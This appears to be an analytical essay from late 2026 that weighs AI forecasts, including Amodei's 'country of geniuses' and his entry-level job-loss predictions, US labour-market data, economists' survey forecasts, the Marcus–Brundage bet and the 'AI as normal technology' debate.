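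Amodei added that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do, how to design it and whether it was secure. He expected AI to make people more productive as long as they did some of this work, though he thought AI would eventually take over all of it.

### A country of geniuses

In the same interview, Amodei repeated a phrase from his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and predicted that what it describes would arrive in two to four years. That month, Anthropic told the US government it expected this in late 2026 or early 2027, which is almost here. Amodei's prediction runs until 2029 and has four parts.

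| Part | Evidence by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| As intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields | AI solved two Millennium Prize problems, but in Epoch AI's test it couldn't invent a training method as good as a recent human one | Met in mathematics only |
| Able to do any remote work | None of the six models that Epoch AI tried on its own staff's tasks met its standard for an employee | Not met |
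| Able to do tasks that take days, weeks or months | METR's 50% time horizon is up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers | Met for days, half the time |
| Numerous enough to be a country | OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on mathematics problems | Met |

The first part is the hardest to judge. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, and in the sciences that do have one, a good idea usually needs an experiment to confirm it. Amodei described a lower level in a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that models were "beginning to do PhD and professional stuff" and were beyond that in code.

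Ten thousand agents is about the population of Tuvalu, so the fourth part is true if a very small country counts. But the agents were copies of one model, so they would tend to have the same weaknesses, whereas some people in a country are good at what others are bad at.

The third part will probably decide the date. If the trends described earlier continue, the 50% horizon will reach a working month between September 2027 and mid-2028. That is later than the date Anthropic gave the government but well within Amodei's own range. A standard that required reliable work, rather than success half the time, would be met later.

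### Half of entry-level white-collar jobs

The jobs prediction comes from Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (28 May 2025). The figures of half and 10–20% are the reporters' paraphrase of what Amodei told them, and they wrote only that this "could" happen. In his own words, he described a future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows 10% a year and "20% of people don't have jobs". He presumably meant an unemployment rate of 20%, because about 41% of American adults already have no job, most of them retired, studying or caring for someone. The article doesn't limit the prediction to one country, but Axios' *Jobs crisis in plain sight* (2025) later said it was about American jobs.

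A usable version would have two criteria, each with a deadline of 28 May 2030:

- The official US unemployment rate is at least 10% in some month.
- The number of Americans in entry-level white-collar jobs is at most half of what it was in May 2025, by a definition of "entry-level" chosen in advance.

The loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs and a rise in unemployment to 10% are separate predictions, and either could come true without the other. About 167 million people in the United States work or are looking for work, so 4% unemployment means 6.7 million people, and 10% would mean 10 million more. The Burning Glass Institute counts about 31.9 million white-collar jobs in the country. If a fifth of those are entry-level (an invented share), losing half of them would put 3.2 million people out of work and raise unemployment from 4% to only about 6%. A wider definition of white-collar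 work would raise the 6% figure, but reaching 10% would probably require heavy losses among experienced or manual workers too.

The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). It had fallen because people left the labour force. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month while 178,000 people left the labour force, which shrank by a million over the year. People who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed, so AI could in principle displace workers without raising the rate. Any such effect must be small so far, because unemployment would be only about 4.6% even if that entire million were still looking for work.

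Amodei's predictions have changed since then. In May 2026 he cited the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Similarly, if AI makes legal advice much cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that lawyers stay busy. But Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, points out that such growth in demand takes time, and that Amodei said at almost the same moment that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies. In June Amodei suggested that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". In 2030 he will be able to cite one of these statements whether or not the job losses have happened, which is one more reason to fix the criteria now.

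Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, disagrees with Amodei about the near term. *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar...* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that McCrory wrote in July that AI had had no significant effect on the American labour market. He found that unemployment had not risen faster among people whose jobs include many tasks that Claude automates than among others. He also forecast that unemployment would not be noticeably higher a year later, "at least not because of AI". That qualification makes his forecast almost as hard to disprove as Amodei's claim about what "could" happen, because someone would first have to establish what caused any rise.

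### The missing jobs

The best evidence for Amodei's side is about hiring. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that the shortfall came mostly from employers not hiring workers rather than laying them off.

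The estimate depends on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by Levanon, an economist at the same institute, gets a gap twice as large for early 2026 by using a different set of industries and a different baseline. Employment in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services grew 1.9% a year from 2015 to 2019, and the paper extends that trend. If the underlying rate after 2019 was really 1.4%, the gap after a little more than six years would be about 1.9 million jobs instead of 3 million, with no change in anything AI did.

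Even a correct measurement of the gap doesn't show what caused it. The paper with the 1.5 million estimate mentions higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree as possible causes. Immigration has also fallen to nearly zero, so a trend based on years of steady workforce growth may be too steep for 2026.

The timing makes AI less likely to be the main cause. Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026) dates the decline in these industries to late 2022. Even in April 2023, the best model, GPT-4, had a time horizon of four minutes. It could help an office worker write an email but could hardly have replaced many office workers. Something else probably started the decline, and AI may have continued it.

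Levanon replies that a gap caused by interest rates or overhiring should have narrowed as conditions settled, but it has widened. That is a good argument against a purely temporary cause. He also notes that all three sectors in his data (banking, media and consulting) are about 8% below trend, which he takes as a sign of a broad shock from AI. This is less convincing, because another common cause, such as expensive borrowing, might also produce equal shortfalls.

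Comparisons within the same economy are more useful, since interest rates affect both groups being compared. In industries where AI use is widespread, the share of job advertisements that were for entry-level posts was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed across the economy as a whole. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark. If AI were the cause, the firms that use it should have cut back most, but they found no strong link between the decline and which firms had adopted AI.

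McCrory also sees weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs. Unemployment among new American graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, according to Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR. Entry-level workers may well be losing out to AI already, but the measured effects are far smaller than the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Even if AI had caused the whole gap of 1.5 million jobs and all of them were entry-level, they would be less than a quarter of entry-level white-collar jobs, again assuming that a fifth of white-collar jobs are entry-level.

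### Adoption, profits and software releases

The effects are small partly because many firms don't use AI. According to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), a quarter of American businesses use it, including more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. These figures count a corner shop and a bank equally, so they understate how many people work somewhere that uses AI. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53% of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% said they used it daily.

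McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. The survey question doesn't measure whether the effect grew at companies that had already reported one, so total profit from AI may have grown. Competition could also lead companies to pass the savings on to customers as lower prices, which would be good for the economy but wouldn't show up in this survey.

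The benefits of AI should appear first in software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match.

A simple calculation shows how both figures can be true. Let $c$ be the share of the work behind a release that consists of coding. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of

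$$\frac{1}{(1-c) + c/2.8}$$

This equals 1.3 when $c$ is about 36%. The other 64% would be design, review, testing and deciding what to build, much the same list of human tasks that Amodei gave in March 2025. Some of the extra code may also be worth little, even if it isn't faulty. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

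The lack of extra downloads matters more for economic growth. If customers already have as many apps as they want, more releases mostly spread the same attention across more apps. For the same technology, a forecaster could report growth of 180% by counting code, 30% by counting releases, or hardly any by counting downloads.

### What economists expect

Amodei's scenario of 10% growth and 20% unemployment is far outside what most economists expect, even if AI improves very quickly. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, also works on LEAP. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took an average of eight hours to complete. Only about 3% of the experts the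 team contacted finished it. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, and the team weighted their answers to correct for experience and region.

The survey used LEAP's slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030. But it asked for the probability that each scenario would get the most votes from a panel, not the share of votes each would get. Economists gave slow progress 39%, moderate 47% and rapid 14%. Before answering, they had seen the LEAP panel's average of about 22% for rapid progress, which may have pulled their figures towards it.

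They then forecast the economy overall and under each scenario. The labour-force participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| Group | Growth a year, 2025–2029 | The same, if progress is rapid | Participation, start of 2030 | The same, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 61.0% | 59.3% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 61.1% | 60.0% |
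| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 62.0% | 59.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 62.0% | 60.6% |

The economists expected 5% unemployment in 2030, or 6% if AI progressed rapidly. For the late 2040s, their rapid-progress forecast was 3.5% economic growth and 55% labor force participation, with about 10 million jobs lost because of AI. AI experts expected 5.3% growth by then.

These effects look small for a world in which AI outperforms every freelance programmer and writes prize-winning novels. One reason is that the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, while the first economic forecasts stop at the beginning of that year, before AI would have reached that level. The economists also expected firms to adopt AI slowly.

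The economists' rapid scenario and the low end of Amodei's range involve roughly the same fall in the share of adults with jobs, despite their different unemployment rates. In November 2026, 59.3% of adults had jobs. The economists' scenario, with 59.3% labour force participation and 6% unemployment, would lower that share to about 55.7%. Unemployment of 10% would lower it to 55.6% if participation stayed at today's level. The economists expect many of those people to leave the labour force, partly because the population is ageing, while Amodei expects them to be looking for jobs. The employment rate, which the government publishes every month, would fall in either case.

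### Figures to look for in 2028 and 2030

Karger and colleagues did not ask about 2028, so the figures for that year below are straight-line estimates. The participation estimates start from the 61.8% rate in November 2026. The growth estimates assume 2.4% a year in 2025 and 2026 and a constant rate for the following three years. The participation figures for moderate progress are the values that would make the economists' scenario forecasts average to their overall forecast.

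| Indicator | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation, December 2028 | 61.6% | 61.3% | 60.2% |
| Participation, January 2030 | 61.5% | 61.1% | 59.3% |
| Growth in 2028 | Below 2.6% | 2.6% to 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Average growth, 2025–2029 | Below 2.5% | 2.5% to 3.3% | 3.3% |

Slow and moderate progress are practically impossible to tell apart this way, since a 0.3-point difference in participation could come from a change in immigration or retirement. Rapid progress is harder to detect than the table suggests, because economists were so unsure what it would do. Taken together, their forecasts put an 80% chance on average growth between 0.7% and 4.6% overall, and between 1.2% and 6.4% if progress is rapid. The chance of rapid progress after seeing the growth figure is

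$$14\% \times \frac{\text{likelihood of that growth if progress is rapid}}{\text{likelihood of that growth overall}}$$

If both ranges are roughly bell-shaped, growth of 3.3% would lower the chance of rapid progress from 14% to about 11%, because the rapid forecasts are spread so widely that any middling figure is unlikely under them. Growth of 5% would raise the chance to about 30%, and growth would have to reach about 5.6% for the chance to pass 50%. A participation rate of 59.3% in January 2030 would also lower the chance, to about 12%, and even a rate of 55% would raise it only to about 40%.

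GDP growth is also an imperfect measure of AI's usefulness, because building data centres adds to GDP whether or not anyone makes good use of them. Rainey credits AI investment with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November. Total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra workers and equipment don't explain, is a better guide. The economists expected it to rise 1.2% a year overall and 2.0% a year if AI progresses rapidly, compared with about 1% recently.

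Tests of AI itself will show much sooner which scenario is happening. Judging by METR's tests, progress in software may already be past the slow scenario, in which AI can do about half of eight-hour freelance jobs by the end of 2030, though METR's tasks are tidier than real freelance work. Knowing the scenario wouldn't settle the disagreement about the economy, because Karger and colleagues found that experts' forecasts for 2050 differ mainly over what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less over how soon such AI will arrive. If tests in 2030 match the rapid scenario while labor force participation is still 61%, the economists will have overestimated how quickly AI changes work, and Amodei will have overestimated it by much more.

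## The Marcus–Brundage bet and the case for slow diffusion

Amodei never said who would decide whether a "country of geniuses" had arrived. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who disagreed about a similar claim, settled that in advance. On 30 December 2024, their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* listed ten tasks, and they bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October, bet that it would, and Marcus bet that it wouldn't. They agreed that eight out of ten would be strong evidence of AGI.

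### The stakes and the judges

If AI can do eight or more of the tasks, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. If $p$ is the chance that AI manages at least eight, Brundage breaks even when

$$2{,}000\,p = 20{,}000\,(1-p), \quad\text{so}\quad p = \tfrac{10}{11} \approx 91\%.$$

Marcus breaks even at the same point, so the bet suits him if he sees more than a 9% chance that AI will fall short. The odds therefore show that Brundage was very confident but give almost no indication of how confident Marcus was, as a later note in the post points out. Both men also promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so charities will get $22,000 and the result decides only who picks them.

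In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning. At that probability, his expected loss was about $16,300.

A panel that both men accept will decide the result. It has broad discretion and can take months, so the verdict may not come until well into 2028. The judges must decide whether each task was technically feasible by the deadline at a modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if no system has done it. This protects Brundage from losing just because nobody built a system to write obituaries, for example, but it makes the judges guess what a system could have done. They must also decide whether the systems are general enough, because the bet allows some tailoring but not ten completely separate systems.

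### The ten tasks in December 2026

| | Task | Status | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow an unseen film, including the jokes and plot twists | Open | Reliability |
| 2 | Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Apparently met | Reliability |
| 3 | Write biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality with no obvious inventions | Open | Reliability |
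| 4 | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Open, but close | Success on many games |
| 5 | Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Apparently met | Reliability |
| 6 | Reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines | Open | Reliability |
| 7 | Write Pulitzer-calibre fiction and non-fiction | Depends on taste | One book of each kind |
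| 8 | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Depends on taste | One screenplay |
| 9 | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries | Open | One discovery |
| 10 | Turn proofs from mathematics papers into a form a computer can check | Apparently met | 20 papers out of 20 |

Leading models can take in about a million tokens at once, several times the length of most novels, and Metaculus users gave a 99% chance that AI would pass a similar novel-reading test before 2030. The judges should use a book published the week of the test, so that the model can't have read reviews. Results on films are harder to predict, because a model has to combine pictures, sound and timing, and there is no agreed list of when to laugh. The judges could compare the moments the model picks with the moments when a cinema audience laughed.

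For legal briefs, the best evidence is OpenAI's GDPval test, in which graders now rarely prefer the human professional's answer. Lawyers have filed briefs that cite invented cases, but software can look up every citation before a brief is filed, and the bet's terms allow that much tailoring.

Obituaries are harder to check because they contain dozens of facts from scattered sources. Suppose an obituary makes 60 factual claims and the AI gets each right 99.5% of the time. It would write a flawless obituary 74% of the time, but ten in a row only 5% of the time. The bet's terms don't specify how many obituaries the judges should read. They rule out only "obvious" hallucinations, so the judges will also have to decide whether an error such as a wrong middle name counts as obvious.

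GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect best score on ARC-AGI-3 is the most relevant result for the video game task because, like the bet, it involves unfamiliar environments. Claude Fable's victory in Pokémon FireRed counts for less because the game is old and guides to it are widely available online. Agents also kept losing Slay the Spire 2 at a moderate difficulty, although the bet asks only for "the basics". Any dispute will probably be over what counts as "almost any" game.

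The wording of the programming task is much stricter. Professional software has bugs, and even a team that averaged one error per 10,000 lines would deliver a bug-free program of that length only about 37% of the time. Marcus and Brundage describe this as a task for human experts, yet few experts could pass it if "bug-free" is taken literally. Agents have written a web browser and a C compiler, but neither was perfect. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would have a 50% time horizon of years or decades on software tasks that are easy to check, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. If that is about right, a single demonstration would look spectacular, but AI would still not meet the requirement to do the task "reliably".

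The proof-checking task became easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. It now covers 20 papers whose proofs rely on results that are already in libraries of computer-checked mathematics or within a few pages of them, though the bettors left the number of pages blank. GPT-6 Astra has already translated the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean, so at least one system can do this kind of work. A perfect score is still hard to get, since a system that succeeds on 95% of papers would get all 20 right only 36% of the time.

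AI's mathematical results are also the best candidates for the discovery task, but people helped guide the work, and mathematicians have barely begun to learn from the proofs. The Navier–Stokes attempt cost more than the bet's suggested limit, although repeating it in late 2027 may be much cheaper.

No score can settle whether AI has met the bet's standard for books and screenplays. The closest evidence comes from Cotra, who asked for a text game at least as good as *Counterfeit Monkey*, one she admires. She avoided an argument about taste by making herself the judge. In *Hurtling through 2026*, both AI models that helped with the grading rated this as clearly not yet achieved.

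The budget would also buy far more drafts than people could read under the bet's terms. At an assumed $50 per million tokens, a 130,000-token novel costs $6.50 to write, so $1 million buys about 150,000 drafts. One might be superb, but someone would have to find it, and the bet allows "little or no human involvement". In ten person-weeks, people could read perhaps 50 drafts.

Three of the tasks require prize-level work (the books, the screenplays and the discoveries). If AI fails all three, Brundage loses even if it does the other seven. If each of those seven has a 90% chance and each prize-level task 25%, and the results are independent, he has about a 34% chance of winning. To reach his break-even point of 91%, he would need about 99% on each of the seven and 60% on each of the three. These figures are rough because success on one task makes success on the others more likely, but a 91%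 chance of winning still looks far too high.

According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. He was very probably right, since AI had apparently solved three a year later.

### What a bet can and can't fix

Marcus often responds to vague forecasts by offering a bet. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered one to Musk in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. Marcus offered another in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, after Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human" by about the end of 2025, and an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Musk accepted neither bet, but this is weak evidence about what he believed, because a billionaire may ignore a bet he expects to win.

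In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, one side thought it had about a 25% chance of winning and the other put that chance at 4%, so both could accept any odds in between. The bet depends on published revenue, with conditions such as Nvidia's data-centre revenue falling below $8.5 billion in a quarter, so it needs no panel of judges. However, a company could meet a condition because of fraud or internal turmoil, without any crash in AI.

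Numerical thresholds can also be too lenient. *zeshen's Shortform* lists terms from a bet offered by the writer Freddie deBoer, who expects AI to leave the economy looking fairly normal. One condition is that the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, stays below 0.60. The US Census Bureau's figure for household income is just under 0.5, so inequality could rise a lot without breaking that condition.

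Marcus and Brundage could have defined "reliably" and still kept their panel. Khoja's *AI and Its Consequences* does this for a system that detects when a chess player touches one piece and moves another, saying it should miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations. A similar rule for legal briefs might require no invented cases in 50 briefs chosen by the panel.

### AI as normal technology

Brundage could win the bet without AI having changed most people's jobs. That wouldn't surprise Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists whose essay *AI as Normal Technology* came out in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027*. They call AI "normal" because they think it is like electricity or the internet, which transformed the economy over decades. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* treats their view as one of two schools of thought about AI.

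*AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from invention to economic effect into four stages. Narayanan's slides about the essay, which have the same title, list an indicator and obstacles for each stage. The table's last column adds a recent reading of each indicator.

| Stage | Indicator | What slows it | Recent reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas | METR's 50% time horizon is up to 27 hours |
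| Products | Uplift studies | Systems are capable but unreliable | 1.04x to 1.2x for open-source developers in early 2026 |
| Early adoption | Surveys | People have to learn new habits, and mistakes can be dangerous | AI assisted 5.7% of US work hours at the end of 2025 |
| Adaptation | Economic indicators | Firms, laws and professions have to reorganise | US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 |

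A benchmark measures only the first stage. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say that a disappointing model shouldn't make anyone more sympathetic to their view, and a breakthrough shouldn't make anyone less so. Their position is consistent, but it means that most AI news can't be evidence against it.

They also insist that making a feature available is different from getting people to use it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on a given day. But use rose sharply when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so the example also shows that one product update can remove an obstacle that might have looked like slow human habit.

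The two sides often read the same kind of evidence differently. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* found in late 2024 that nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, but for only 1% to 5% of work hours. People who believe in fast change quote the first figure, while Narayanan and Kapoor quote the second. Similarly, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, while Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. The number depends on what counts as use, so anyone making a forecast about doctors would have to define it.

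Their later essays apply the argument to particular kinds of work. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, divide the job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and taking responsibility for the result. AI has greatly sped up the writing, which they say was never the bottleneck. As evidence against mass layoffs, they note that New York asks companies that announce large job cuts whether AI was a reason. In the first year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none said yes. By late May 2026, one company had said yes, and it accounted for 46 of about 25,000 workers.

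That is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies may have reasons not to tick the box and, as the authors themselves argue, AI affects employment mostly by slowing hiring. They cite research by Federal Reserve economists that found the number of software engineers was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI.

In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) puts more weight on reliability. An agent that scores 70% might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, so a firm can use it for those. Or it might fail any task 30% of the time, without warning, which makes it nearly useless unsupervised. Narayanan's group also tests whether small changes worsen an agent's performance, whether it can detect its own failures, and how much damage those failures do. Across about two years of model releases, accuracy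 rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points.

Even so, a small rise from a high level can matter. Going from 85% to 92.5% halves the failure rate, which could be enough to make a product usable.

### What would count for and against it by 2030

Narayanan has named several observations that would change his mind, most of them in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, his 2025 debate with Cotra. Others come from *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), a joint statement with some of the AI 2027 team, and from his and Kapoor's own predictions.

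| Subject | Against slow diffusion | For slow diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday assistants | One general assistant handles email, bookings and purchases as dependably as a person | Agents ace the benchmarks but still sometimes fail to book a flight |
| Learning | AI masters a messy job, such as planning weddings, almost entirely in simulation | Each new job needs years of data from real use |
| AI companies | AI leads teams, handles purchasing and moves large sums of money | People still make those decisions |
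| Forecasting elections and wars | AI clearly beats teams of trained people with simple tools | The teams keep up |
| Work | Employment in many office jobs falls sharply within two or three years of a new capability | AI-assisted hours and job descriptions change gradually |
| "Strong AGI", able to do nearly everything top people can, faster and more cheaply | It exists and people are using it | It doesn't exist |

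The last row is decisive because the joint statement accepts that if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade, the normal-technology view has failed or is no longer useful. The forecasting row is the easiest to turn into a question with a date, since the outcomes are public and the two sides' Brier scores can be compared.

Some results would not show which side is right, because both sides allowed for them. Both said in 2025 that AI might saturate nearly all the leading benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that at the end of 2029 it might still fail to book a flight to Paris. Both also expected that in early 2029 AI would be unable to discover new science independently. The mathematical results of 2026 are evidence against that shared prediction, at least if mathematics is a science and people helped little enough for the work to count as independent.

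A few more ordinary years would also be only weak evidence for the slow view, because AI 2027 predicts that AI will remain a normal technology until shortly before strong AGI. Suppose strong AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by a certain date on the fast view and almost no chance on the slow view. If it doesn't arrive by then, someone who started out undecided should raise their confidence in the slow view only from 50% to about 59%.

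### AI companies as the fastest adopters

The AI Futures Project's strongest objection is that Narayanan and Kapoor look at cautious institutions such as hospitals and courts, but the pace depends on the most aggressive users. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use their own models and can do so months before anyone else. If AI speeds up AI research, capabilities could advance very far while hospitals are still running pilot projects. Much better AI could then help remove the other barriers, for instance by needing less data to learn a job.

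The first half of this argument has held up well. Evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that slow diffusion hasn't held back AI inside these companies.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the remaining obstacles are outside the laboratory. Drug trials, for example, can take 10 to 15 years however good the models are. In the July talk, Narayanan said that self-improvement could mean anything from automatically testing small changes to replacing the creativity of the whole research community. He expects near-term gains to be in things that are easy to measure, such as speed and efficiency. In two experiments from 2026, agents did poorly at inventing a training method and at answering open research questions, which supports his view.

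This answer works well for drugs and regulated professions but less well for harm. Cotra objected in the debate that the most conservative adopters determine when the last job is automated, but not when the first explosive consequence occurs, and that criminals won't wait for regulators. Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws before most firms had reorganised anything around AI.

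It is also unclear whether every obstacle is external. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* examines the essay's claim that each round of progress has to wait for people to use the previous one widely, and suggests that general skills learned on easy-to-check tasks may carry over to others. The most important case is reliability, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as a barrier to adoption. But much of it depends on the model, which a company could improve without waiting for customers. Narayanan conceded to Cotra that closing the gap slowly is likely but "not logically required". He and Kapoor also admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

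Cotra suggested a test that doesn't require waiting for effects across the whole economy. A small team would try to build an agent reliable enough to plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. Narayanan said success would be "super convincing". When Cotra checked in August 2026, AI was still far from organising a wedding for 100 guests.
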